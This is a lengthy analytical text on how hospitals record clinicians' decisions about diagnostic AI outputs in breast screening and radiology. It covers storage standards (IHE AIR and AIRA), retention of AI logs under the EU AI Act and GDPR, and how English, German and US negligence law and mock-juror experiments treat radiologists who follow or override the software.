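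To link the systems, the hospital needs identifiers that appear in all of them, such as the patient's number and the *accession number*, which identifies one examination. The systems' clocks must also agree. If the clock on the workstation in the example were two minutes slow, its log would show the AI's output appearing on the screen at 10:15, a minute before the radiologist's first judgement. Her independent reading would look as if she had made it with the AI's help.

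The American College of Radiology links AI results with radiologists' reports in its Assess-AI registry. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) includes the reporting physician but accepts only final reports. The registry can therefore show whether the report agreed with the AI, but not whether the radiologist changed her mind after seeing its output.

Two drafts could make linking easier. HL7's *DICOM® SR to FHIR Resource Mapping IG* explains how to convert structured results from the image archive, including the identity of the algorithm, into FHIR, a common format for exchanging patient data. HL7, which develops FHIR, has not yet authorised this version for publication. IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report* (2026) is a draft format that would make the radiologist's report itself machine-readable.

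### Standards for storing AI results

Most hospitals store medical images in a format called DICOM. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an international organisation, publishes *profiles*, detailed instructions for using DICOM and similar standards so that products from different vendors work together.

IHE's *AI Results* (AIR) profile covers how to store and display what the software found. These results include findings such as "pneumothorax is present", measurements, locations and outlines, and the image archive keeps them with the images they describe. DICOM's *TID 4019 Algorithm Identification* (2026) requires the algorithm's name and version, but the manufacturer and parameters are optional, so a vendor can follow this template without recording the algorithm's threshold.

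A second profile, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), records what the clinician thought of the AI's result. She can accept, reject or modify it, or add a finding that the AI missed. Separate labels mark results that nobody assessed and results that she could not judge. The profile also records who made the assessment and when.

The radiologist in the example would reject the outlined area. The archive would then hide the rejected result from ordinary clinical use, but authorised users could still retrieve it. Hiding it keeps a false alarm from misleading other doctors, but the radiologist at the next screening round might not learn that the software had once marked the place where a tumour is now growing.

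AIRA does not cover the whole decision record. It has no code for why a clinician rejected a result, or for a judgement the clinician made before seeing the AI's result. If a second clinician reassesses the result, her name replaces the first clinician's in the new version, so an auditor has to retrieve the older version to find out who decided what. The profile requires display software to be able to log that it retrieved a study. This log entry shows that the AI's result was available at a certain time, but not that the radiologist looked at it.

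The label "accepted" can also mislead. When a hospital uses AIRA to monitor performance, every result that nobody marks as incorrect may automatically count as accepted. An auditor then can't tell a result that a radiologist checked from one she ignored.

Neither profile is final. IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain*, a list of the organisation's profiles with entries up to March 2026, lists both as trial implementations, which means vendors can build and test them but the text may change. According to the working notes of IHE's radiology committee, 13 vendors tested AIR between 2022 and 2025. The committee considered making AIR final in 2025 but did not. It thinks differences in how vendors use the profile may require a change that breaks compatibility. In February 2026 the committee judged the assessment profile "Too New".

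Radiology Today reports that some vendors deliver their output as PDFs or static screenshots instead of structured results. Under AIRA, a clinician can only accept or reject such a file as a whole. If a screenshot shows three marked lesions and she agrees with two, neither "accept" nor "reject" is accurate.

### How long the data must be kept

The EU's AI Act contains three duties on logs. Like its duties on human oversight, they will apply to medical devices from August 2028. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the logs must contain, including the identity of the people who verified each match. It has no such list for diagnostic systems and does not expressly require their logs to include a clinician's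 first judgement or reason for an override.

Article 19 requires manufacturers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of hospitals. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

Six months is a very short time to keep the log of a missed diagnosis. In the example, a hospital that kept the log for only the minimum period could delete it in September 2025, 13 months before the woman's diagnosis. English law generally gives her three years to sue from the injury or, if later, from when she knew or should have known the relevant facts, so she would have until at least October 2029.

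| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | At least 6 months |
| Japan, doctors' clinical records | 5 years |
| United States, mammograms and reports | At least 5 years, or 10 if the woman has no further mammograms at that facility |
| NHS guidance in England, adult hospital records | 8 years after the patient was last seen |
| Germany, treatment records | 10 years after the end of treatment |
| England, time limit for negligence claims | Usually 3 years from the injury or later knowledge; for children, from their 18th birthday |
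| Germany, time limit for claims for bodily injury | 3 years from the end of the year in which the patient learns the relevant facts, and no more than 30 years from the act |

If a hospital kept its AI logs for as long as its medical records, the logs would be available for most claims. It is less clear whether medical-records law already requires this. German law, for example, requires doctors to record the findings and measures essential for present and future treatment. An AI score that influenced the diagnosis could well be essential, but the exact time it appeared on the screen probably isn't.

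The AI Act supports keeping logs for longer than six months, because the period must be appropriate to the system's purpose. Screening programmes often invite women only every two or three years, and a missed cancer can take that long to come to light. A log deleted after six months can't help anyone investigate such an error. Data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as they need it, but it accepts the defence of legal claims as a reason for keeping health data. A hospital can therefore justify a longer period if it sets one in advance and restricts access.

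Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions and their likely consequences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Berz argues that the right in effect requires interpretable records. A hospital that has deleted the model version and thresholds would struggle to explain an old decision. But the provision sets no retention period, and it mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a specialist meaningfully reviewed the case, the patient may have to rely on her general right to a copy of her data, which covers her medical records and any stored score about her.

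### When the record is missing

If the woman sues and the hospital has only the signed report, the court may draw an *adverse inference*, a conclusion against a party that failed to keep or produce evidence it should have had. The principle goes back at least to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. This assumption was about the stones' value, not about whether the goldsmith had them.

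Berz applies two more recent English cases to AI. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), a claim for hearing loss, the employer should have measured the noise at work but had not. The Court of Appeal therefore assessed the claimant's evidence more favourably and treated the employer's submissions with scepticism. Otherwise, the employer would have benefited from its own failure to measure the noise.

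In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a medical negligence case, the claimant asked the High Court to draw an inference from the absence of a call log. The court refused because there was no duty to preserve the log. It held that whether such an inference is justified depends on the context, including whether there was a duty to keep the material and how closely the material relates to the alleged breach. The judge also said that the principle allowing such inferences does not reverse the burden of proof.

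If the burden were reversed, the woman would win unless the hospital proved that it had acted properly or that its failure had made no difference. With an adverse inference, she still has to show that breach and causation are more likely than not, but the court counts the missing record in her favour.

For example, the patient's expert might testify that the tumour was visible in 2025 and that a competent radiologist would have recalled her. The hospital might reply that the radiologist compared the area with earlier images, but have no record of it. The court could then disbelieve the hospital, which might decide whether there was a breach. But if the experts agree that no radiologist could have seen the tumour, the missing record wouldn't help her prove breach. An AI log is also of very little use in deciding causation, which depends on how the tumour grew and whether earlier treatment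 would have helped.

Berz derives two conditions for drawing an inference from missing evidence in cases involving AI. The evidence should be missing because someone breached a duty, such as a duty to retain the model's outputs, and it should be the kind of information the duty exists to protect. If both conditions are met, she argues, a party that uses a black box may not be able to "hide inside it". She thinks statutory logging duties strengthen the case for an inference but are not the only possible basis for one.

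This is a plausible extension of the two cases, but neither involved AI, and *Shawe-Lincoln* also helps hospitals. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could argue that it had met the AI Act's minimum and had no duty to keep them longer. The claimant would have to show that seven months was not an appropriate period, or that another rule required the hospital to keep them. An English hospital isn't subject to the AI Act in its domestic work, so a claimant there would have to rely on medical-records rules, professional standards or the hospital's own policy. Although a hospital can be blamed for deleting a score, it can hardly be blamed for failing to keep a readable account of the model's internal calculations if none existed.

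A claimant might also invoke *res ipsa loquitur*, the principle that some accidents are in themselves evidence of negligence. Berz thinks this argument will often fail, because validated software makes mistakes even when everyone has been careful, and because several parties control the software.

German law goes further than English law. If a doctor has not recorded a medically required, essential measure, or has not kept the record, courts presume that the measure did not take place. If a second reading was required and there is no record of one, the hospital has to prove that it happened. But the presumption covers only whether the measure took place, so the patient must generally still prove that the omission harmed her.

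In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a product liability case about a vaccine, the EU Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but rejected any rule under which certain facts would always prove causation. Berz thinks the judgment helps claimants who lack evidence because someone breached the AI Act's record-keeping rules. Its relevance to ordinary negligence claims is less certain, because it protects rights under EU law and those claims arise under national law.

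### What an audit of overrides can show

Decision records are also useful outside lawsuits. IHE's proposal for an assessment profile envisaged hospitals keeping radiologists' assessments to detect changes in the software's performance, and passing them on to the vendor or regulator. A hospital can also use decision records to study how its clinicians work with the AI, but counting overrides is not enough for that.

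Suppose two radiologists each review 1,000 AI outputs and override 100, and 20 of each radiologist's overrides later prove wrong. Because the decisions are yes or no, each radiologist's other 80 overrides corrected AI errors.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Accepted outputs | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 100 |
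| All errors by the AI | 90 | 180 |
| Share of the AI's errors corrected | 89% | 44% |
| Errors in the final decisions | 30 | 120 |

Radiologists A and B both override 10% of the AI's outputs, and both are right in 80% of their overrides. Yet B's patients are exposed to four times as many errors as A's, and an audit of overrides alone would miss the difference. If the hospital had other specialists check a random sample of 100 outputs that each radiologist had accepted, it would find about one error for A and 11 for B, assuming the checks were accurate.

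Even the full table doesn't prove that B is the worse radiologist. Each radiologist prevented 60 more errors than she caused, and B may have had harder cases or a less accurate version of the software. The decision record includes the model's version and uncertainty, which help to separate these explanations.

The hospital also needs to know whether the 20 wrong overrides were missed cancers or needless recalls. With the weights from the earlier example, a missed cancer counts as 50 and a needless recall as 1. If the radiologist missed 20 cancers and spared 80 healthy women a recall, her overrides caused a loss of 1,000 and prevented a loss of 80. If she instead recalled 20 women needlessly and found 80 cancers, her overrides caused a loss of 20 and prevented a loss of 4,000.

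The figure of 20 may also be too low. If a radiologist recalls a woman against the AI's advice, further tests soon show who was right, but if the radiologist dismisses the AI's suspicion, the woman has no further tests and a mistake may take years to appear. So nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 overrides in Aberdeen were wrong. Because of chance, a radiologist who made 20 errors in 100 overrides could plausibly have a long-run error rate anywhere from 13% to 29%.

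An override that turns out to be wrong doesn't necessarily show bad judgement either. If a radiologist correctly estimates that 100 women each have a 1% risk of cancer and clears them all, on average one will have cancer. If the recall threshold is 2%, all 100 decisions are still sound. Reviewers should therefore judge each decision from what the radiologist could see at the time, before they learn the outcome.

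The most worrying cases may not count as overrides. If a radiologist drops a correct decision to recall a patient because the AI score is low, her final decision agrees with the AI, and the change shows only in the record of her first judgement. An audit should look for this pattern specifically.

### The objection that records encourage agreement

A clinician might object that a record of every disagreement helps claimants. If she overrides a warning and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can use the record to show that the software was right and that she dismissed it. There is no such record when she agrees with the software and both are wrong, so she may decide that agreeing is safer, particularly if she has to type a reason only when she disagrees. The next section describes experiments in which mock jurors judged such disagreements.

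This is a serious objection to a system that records only overrides. But leaving out the clinician's reason removes evidence that could help her without removing the evidence against her. The image archive or the vendor's log may still contain the AI's warning, and the signed report shows that she did not act on it. Berz notes that English courts expect an explanation when a clinician departs from an established protocol, and may infer negligence if there is none. An explanation written at the time is also more convincing than one written after the cancer diagnosis.

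The hospital can reduce the pressure to agree with the AI by asking for the same information in every case. The radiologist would enter her first judgement before seeing the AI's output, then give a brief reason for her final decision, whether or not it matches the AI's. At ten seconds per case, this would take a radiologist who reads 5,000 cases about 14 hours a year. It would also make careless agreement visible, so agreeing with the AI would no longer be the safe choice.

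Some legal systems protect audits. In the United States, a 2005 federal statute restricts the use in court of certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations. Original medical records don't have this protection, so a hospital can discuss its radiologists' errors in confidence but can't use the statute to hide what happened to a particular patient.

Full records will still hurt some clinicians. A display log might show that a radiologist spent four seconds on an examination with a visible tumour. She may have had no choice if the hospital gave her too many cases, and the log would also be evidence of that. It is still unclear whether recording overrides makes clinicians more likely to agree with the AI. A hospital could test this by introducing the records in some reading rooms first and comparing how often radiologists with and without them correct the AI's known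 errors.

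## Negligence when the clinician and the AI disagree

A good decision record can show whether the clinician or the AI was right about a patient, but that doesn't settle a negligence claim. A clinician can be wrong without being negligent, and even a careless clinician does not always owe damages.

Organisations that defend doctors doubt that this distinction will protect their members. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes Medical Protection's complaint that clinicians may face an allegation of negligence if they reject an appropriate AI output, and may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, if they follow an inappropriate one.

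### Four outcomes for one patient

Suppose a woman with a small tumour attends breast screening. The AI advises either recall, which is correct, or routine screening, which is wrong. The radiologist follows the advice or overrides it. If the radiologist doesn't recall her, the cancer is found 18 months later, after it has spread to the lymph nodes.

| The radiologist | Harm | Breach | Causation |
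|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a correct output and recalls the woman | No late diagnosis | Makes no difference without harm | Does not arise |
| Follows a wrong output and doesn't recall her | Diagnosis 18 months late | Depends on whether a competent radiologist could have cleared these images | Would a careful reading have led to recall, and would earlier treatment have helped? |
| Overrides a wrong output and recalls her | No late diagnosis | Makes no difference without harm | Does not arise |
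| Overrides a correct output and doesn't recall her | Diagnosis 18 months late | Depends on whether a competent radiologist could have dismissed the AI's finding | Following the output would have led to recall, but would earlier treatment have helped? |

If the radiologist recalls the woman, there is no claim for a late diagnosis, even if the radiologist approved the AI's advice without opening the images, because her carelessness injured nobody. The radiologist's employer or regulator could still object to it.

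If a clinician follows a wrong AI output, her liability depends largely on what she did before agreeing with it. If she studied the images properly and missed a tumour because it was barely visible, she would have made the same decision without the AI and has probably not breached her duty. If she only glanced at the images because the AI had classified them as normal, that may well be a breach, but the claim still fails if a careful reading wouldn't have revealed the tumour.

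The clinician's legal position is worst if she saw the tumour and then dropped her suspicion because the AI disagreed. Ueda and colleagues, writing about this situation under Japanese law, argue that using advanced AI doesn't reduce a physician's duty of care. They say the duty may now include staying able to diagnose without AI and properly evaluating outputs that conflict with one's own findings. But dropping a suspicion isn't automatically negligent. If good studies showed that the software was better than radiologists at telling this kind of shadow from a tumour, its low score would be a reason to worry less.

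Overriding a correct output looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Most women flagged by screening software are healthy. A radiologist who reads carefully and dismisses many such flags will be right nearly every time, but she will occasionally send home a woman with cancer, and that woman's lawyer will see only her case, in which the software was right.

If the AI wrongly recommends recalling a woman without cancer and the radiologist follows the recommendation, she has unnecessary tests. She seldom has much of a claim, because English law doesn't normally compensate anxiety alone and most biopsies cause no lasting injury. A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to recall too many women.

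### The English tests

English courts judge a doctor's conduct by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). The patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions. The defendants were not negligent, because they had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper.

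In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that expert opinion supporting a doctor's conduct must also have a logical basis. If the opinion concerns the risks and benefits of a practice, the experts must have weighed them. The claim still failed in that case, which concerned a doctor's failure to intubate a child who then died.

Suppose most radiologists would have recalled the woman in the example after the AI's warning, but a responsible minority would have cleared her because the area looked unchanged since her last mammogram. Under *Bolam*, the radiologist who cleared her has not breached the duty of care. But if the only reason anyone could give for clearing her was a general dislike of software, a court could reject that opinion as illogical under *Bolitho*. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) as a case in which the court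 was willing to scrutinise the failure to use an available diagnostic technology. Serious harm was unlikely, but the court found the failure to refer the patient logically indefensible.

Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm was, how burdensome a precaution would have been, and how useful the defendant's conduct was. The cost-based rule for deferral uses roughly the same factors, but judges don't put numbers on them. A radiologist who could have settled her doubts by opening last year's images will find it hard to explain why she didn't. She can more easily defend a decision not to recall every woman with a faint shadow, because that precaution would burden thousands of healthy women.

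The *Bolam* test does not apply to the question of what an image shows. *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (2000) concerned cervical smears that screeners had wrongly reported as negative. The Court of Appeal accepted that what the slides showed was a question of fact for the judge, even though the experts disagreed. In a mammography claim, a judge could likewise decide that the tumour was visible and then ask whether a competent radiologist could have missed or dismissed it. The AI's mark might support the claim that something was visible, but the court would still need expert evidence because software also marks healthy tissue.

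AI has not replaced these tests. NHS Resolution (2026), which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says the law on breach still centres on *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took a similar view in July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce expects courts to rely on expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done, and to take regulatory guidelines into account. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the taskforce's statement is likely to be influential but isn't binding.

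### The American standard of care

US malpractice law varies by state. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told mock jurors, in fairly typical wording, that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances of the case". The word "ordinarily" makes professional custom the standard. In other states, the test is what a reasonable physician would have done, and custom is only evidence of that.

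A court can find a whole profession's custom inadequate, and *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is famous partly because such a decision is unusual. The Supreme Court of Washington held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a patient under 40 a pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test people of that age. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and it could have saved her sight.

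Price, Gerke and Cohen's *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes that American doctors are legally safer giving standard care. It considers eight situations, which vary by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is right, and whether the physician follows it. Liability is likely in only two, when the physician rejects a correct recommendation to give standard care and when she follows a wrong recommendation to depart from it. A physician who always gives standard care avoids both, even if some patients would have done better with the AI's non-standard suggestion. The law thus encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which loses much of its potential benefit.

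This argument works best for treatment. If the standard dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and the AI recommends 20, the customary choice is clear. When a radiologist reads a mammogram, custom requires her to look carefully and form an opinion, but there is no customary answer to whether a particular shadow is a tumour, so she can't avoid liability by choosing one.

Custom may also change. Once most radiologists use a product and look again when it marks something, a radiologist who ignores the marks is no longer giving customary care. Price, Gerke and Cohen expected the standard of care to shift this way, so their advice is safest where AI is new.

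### Relying on an output that turns out to be wrong

Berz considers a clinician who uses an AI tool to look for early brain tumours. The tool doesn't flag a tumour, so the clinician orders no further tests, and the patient suffers irreversible harm. If an institution such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the NHS, has recommended the tool, Berz thinks relying on it is reasonable at first sight. Clyde & Co expect the defendant in such a case to argue that reasonable reliance is not a breach of duty. If the court agrees, the claim against the clinician fails, and the patient may have to pursue the tool's developer or supplier instead.

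The defence is weaker if the clinician had a reason to distrust this output, such as using the tool outside its intended scope or for a patient from a group on which nobody had validated it. For example, the hospital in north-west England doesn't use its skin-lesion software on the soles of the feet, so a doctor there who relied on its result for a mole on a patient's sole would have little defence. Berz also thinks it could be negligent to rely on a system known to give inconsistent outputs. The same may apply if the region the system highlights doesn't fit its diagnosis and the clinician does nothing to test the result.

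Berz argues that the clinician may have a duty to investigate further if life is at stake and the output has no discernible rationale. But if an examination or laboratory test independently confirms the output, the clinician may rely on it even if nobody can explain how the software produced it.

NHS Resolution is stricter, advising that clinicians should "always" check the results of an AI process before making a clinical decision, as they would with any other test. It expects claimants to ask whether the clinician failed to apply her own judgement or disregarded the system's known limitations. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce also thinks that poor understanding of a tool will count against a professional who relied on it.

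How much checking is enough remains unclear. A radiologist can check a marked lesion in seconds, but to check a "normal" result properly, she must read the whole examination. If that were always necessary, she could never use software to save reading time without risking a claim. NHS Resolution allows for exceptions, because it describes AI as a support for clinical judgement "unless explicitly authorised otherwise". A court might also accept a quicker check if responsible radiologists had adopted it and a clinical trial had shown that it was safe.

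Some errors are too unlikely or too unfamiliar to make anyone negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground injured a woman in the road, but the club had not been negligent in continuing to play because such an injury was so unlikely. Berz suggests that a court could similarly accept the small remaining risk of a beneficial AI system if reasonable safeguards were in place.

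In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients became paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital was not liable because the profession didn't yet know of this danger. A clinician could use the same defence if a new model failed on a type of tumour without any earlier sign of the problem. The defence gets weaker with every published report of the same failure. If the manufacturer had warned hospitals a month earlier, the clinician could hardly call the failure unforeseeable.

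### Whether a clinician must follow the AI

Berz argues that doctors in England currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. She says such a duty could arise if the use of the tool was lawful and clinically appropriate, an authoritative institution had endorsed it, and the clinician could interpret the output. Even then, the clinician could depart from the output if they gave a clinically reasoned explanation.

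In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by contrast, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict that once a machine is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law "will require the use of the superior technology" in some areas of diagnosis. They don't welcome this, and warn in their subtitle that tort law, which includes negligence, could lead to over-reliance on machine learning.

**Lawful use.** Berz and Froomkin's team have little to disagree about here. A court can't expect clinicians to follow a device they aren't allowed to use, and evidence that a device is superior normally applies only to the patients and purposes it was tested for. Berz counts informed consent among the requirements for lawful use. If a system is known to be less accurate for the patient's group, the doctor may have to disclose the extra risk of misdiagnosis. If nobody has tested the system on that group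 and no problem is known, Berz thinks the doctor may have no such duty. This gives hospitals an incentive not to test their systems on such groups.

The main disagreement is over endorsement. Berz argues that individual clinicians can't assess a complex system's statistical validity and need a body such as NICE or a Royal College (a professional body for a medical specialty) to do it for them. She also notes that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this particular doctor. Its average performance may also hide worse results for patients with rare conditions or from ethnic minorities. A duty based on averages alone would sacrifice these patients to benefit the majority.

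But *Bolitho* allows an English court to reject a professional practice as illogical without waiting for an institution to act, and an American court did something similar in *Helling*. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is highly effective at identifying tumours. Mills & Reeve's summary adds that the system "could have been procured at reasonable cost" but doesn't mention any institutional endorsement. Endorsement therefore looks more like strong evidence of what a reasonable clinician would do than a strict precondition. Berz herself accepts that professional custom may eventually replace endorsement.

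The taskforce's example also assumes, somewhat unrealistically, that the radiologist could choose the software. Berz reports that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of which are legally necessary. A radiologist employed by a hospital can't complete them alone. If failing to buy good software is negligent, the hospital is usually the more natural defendant, and the next section covers its position.

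Berz requires the clinician to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made a particular recommendation, but not how the algorithm works. A useful display might show the lesion's size and growth, the range of uncertainty, and whether the patient resembles those in the training data. She argues that clinicians can hardly have a duty to follow a recommendation that nobody can question.

This is the weakest of her three conditions. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Berz replies that drug regulation gives doctors an assurance that the validation of AI doesn't yet provide. That is a good reason to demand better trials, but it suggests that strong evidence of accuracy could make up for a missing explanation. Explanations can also mislead. And when software reports that a mammogram is normal, there is no lesion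 for it to explain. If courts took the condition literally, they would find a duty to follow the AI far more often when it flagged a possible lesion than when it reported a normal scan, though that may be right for patients.

Both sides sometimes confuse a duty to use AI with a duty to obey it. The radiologists in the MASAI trial used the software but didn't recall most of the women with the highest scores, and they still found more cancers than the control group. A court could hold that a competent radiologist would have used such software but would have been free to reject its advice.

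Ueda and colleagues regard a physician's duty to use AI and duty to follow it as open questions in Japan. If using AI becomes the normal way to diagnose, failing to use it might breach the duty of care. If AI becomes more accurate than humans in some field, a physician who overrides it and harms a patient could face significant liability. They want medical societies to write guidelines on when an override is justified, which would give courts a better basis for judging an override than its outcome.

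### Proving that the error caused the harm

Even if the radiologist breached her duty, the patient must show that careful treatment would probably have prevented the injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The resulting delay in treatment reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Many American states allow compensation for a lost chance, so a patient there can recover damages for the same delay.

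The evidence on causation also depends on what the radiologist did with the AI. If she overrode a correct warning, the stored output shows that following it would have led to a recall. If she never used the software, the patient has to establish what it would have found. According to Mills & Reeve, the taskforce expects experts to rerun systems and test different scenarios. Clyde & Co are less optimistic, because it may be hard to replicate the result of using the AI appropriately.

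Average accuracy is a poor substitute for such a test, because the patient is suing over a cancer that a radiologist missed, and such cancers are harder to detect. Software that detects 73% of all cancers may therefore have had a less than even chance of finding hers. In earlier studies, the software used in MASAI gave its top score to fewer than half of interval cancers, so it would probably not have given that score to hers, although a lower threshold might have caught it.

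English courts are reluctant to rely on statistics of this kind. Berz compares the problem with *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), in which the court considered whether a statistical link between contraceptive pills and cardiovascular injury could establish causation. One possible test was whether the pills had at least doubled the risk. Hospital records would rarely be good enough to show that a radiologist's failure to use AI had doubled a woman's risk of a late diagnosis.

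The ordinary rule has exceptions, but the sources disagree about how far they reach. In *Fairchild* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists couldn't show which exposure had caused the workers' cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a defendant to have materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce sees no reason why this approach couldn't apply to AI. Berz calls it a narrowly confined exception, citing a 2012 decision in which the Supreme Court declined to extend it. Her caution seems justified for a missed tumour, where the difficulty is usually working out how the cancer would have responded to earlier treatment, an old problem in medical negligence that is unrelated to AI.

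### When the AI has marked the case as uncertain

A clinician should find it easier to defend overriding an AI diagnosis that is marked as uncertain. Berz suggests that a reasonable clinician may have to engage with a recommendation if a validated system makes it with high confidence and within its intended scope. A low-confidence recommendation gives the clinician less reason to change her mind. She still has to examine the patient or the images properly, because her own judgement now matters more.

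The same mark makes it harder to defend a clinician who followed a wrong output. If the screen showed "probably benign, low confidence" and she sent the patient home without further checks, she can't plausibly say that she had no reason to doubt the software. NHS Resolution's question about disregarded limitations would apply directly. This argument depends on what the screen showed, because an uncertainty range recorded only in the vendor's log gives the clinician no warning.

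If the system defers without giving an output, the specialist has nothing to follow or override. She makes her own diagnosis, and the court judges it by the ordinary standard for someone in her position. That standard is objective, so a junior doctor who takes on the specialist's task isn't held to a lower one because she is inexperienced. Some clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment may have treated the missing output as a sign of health. A doctor who did so in practice might well be negligent, because a deferral shows only that the system was uncertain.

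Deferral may also affect how much care is reasonable. A specialist who knows that a case is difficult has more reason to look at earlier images or ask a colleague. But responsible doctors disagree more often about difficult cases, so *Bolam* protects a wider range of conclusions. A specialist who makes a thorough effort but reaches the wrong answer therefore has a fairly strong defence, while one who treats the case as routine has a weak one. Deferral is weaker evidence of difficulty when it is common. In the Dutch mammography simulation, most examinations went to radiologists, so a deferral would hardly have marked a woman's case as unusual.

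A clinician who followed an incorrect AI diagnosis has the best defence when the software reported high confidence, provided that its confidence is normally a good guide to whether it is right. If published tests had already shown that the model reported high confidence whether it was right or wrong, a score of 0.95 would help her defence little.

### How mock jurors judge the clinician

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice trials, so their attitude to AI could matter as much as legal theory. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues tested it with an invented case. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating physician wants to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, and a radiologist checks a CT scan for a brain bleed. The radiologist misses a bleed, the patient receives the drug, and the bleed causes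 irreversible brain damage.

A 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* varied what the AI had found. A 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health* kept the AI's finding the same and varied when the radiologist had read the scan.

| Experiment | What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2025 | The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| 2025 | The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
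| 2026 | The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result | 74.7% |
| 2026 | The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan first without the AI's result and then with it | 52.9% |

In every version of the 2025 experiment, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same injury. More jurors blamed the radiologist if the AI had found the bleed. The difference between using no AI and using an AI that also missed the bleed was smaller and may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that agreeing with a wrong AI protects a doctor. In a second scenario, about a missed cancer, jurors were also harsher if the AI had detected the cancer.

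Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, an announcement from the university of one of the researchers, reports that telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced perceived liability. AJMC adds that jurors were especially lenient if they knew the error rates and the radiologist had agreed with the AI. A juror who hears only that "the AI found the bleed" may assume its alarms are reliable, and will probably see an override differently after learning that many are false. When an AI that rarely misses a bleed does miss one, a radiologist who also misses it seems less careless, because the bleed was presumably hard to see.

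The numbers have to apply to the patient in question, however. A false-alarm figure from routine screening, where disease is rare, would mislead a jury about a patient with symptoms in an emergency department.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that in the 2026 experiment, 106 of 142 jurors (74.6%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the images once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read them twice. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points. The result after two readings is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, but the two experiments had different participants.

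It isn't clear what impressed the jurors, and Penn State confirms that the study didn't explore the reasons. The second version of the story adds both an extra reading and an opinion formed without the AI, and either could make the radiologist seem more careful. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a version in which she reads the scan twice with the AI's result on the screen. The study also doesn't show whether reading first without AI helps a radiologist if the AI misses the bleed too.

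Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that such attitudes give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI, because an override that turns out to be wrong "will be used against you". Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them. The finding also complicates Price, Gerke and Cohen's advice, because a doctor who uses AI only to confirm her own judgement may be within the law, but jurors may still hold it against her if the AI disagrees with her and proves right.

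### Why the experiments don't predict verdicts

The mock jurors each read a short account of the case online, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for both sides and must reach a verdict together. In a jury of 12 people who thought like the participants, about nine would initially side with the patient if the clinician had done a single reading, and about six if the clinician had done two. Neither number determines who would win, because many states require all or most jurors to agree and discussion could move the group in either direction.

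The story also left out the evidence that malpractice trials usually depend on. Participants had to decide whether the radiologist had used the care "ordinarily used by radiologists", but apparently nobody told them what radiologists ordinarily do when an AI flags a scan. In court, experts would argue about that, about whether the bleed was visible, and about whether it caused the brain damage, which the story presented as a fact. Participants judged only whether the radiologist had met her duty of care, so the results don't show how much compensation they would have awarded.

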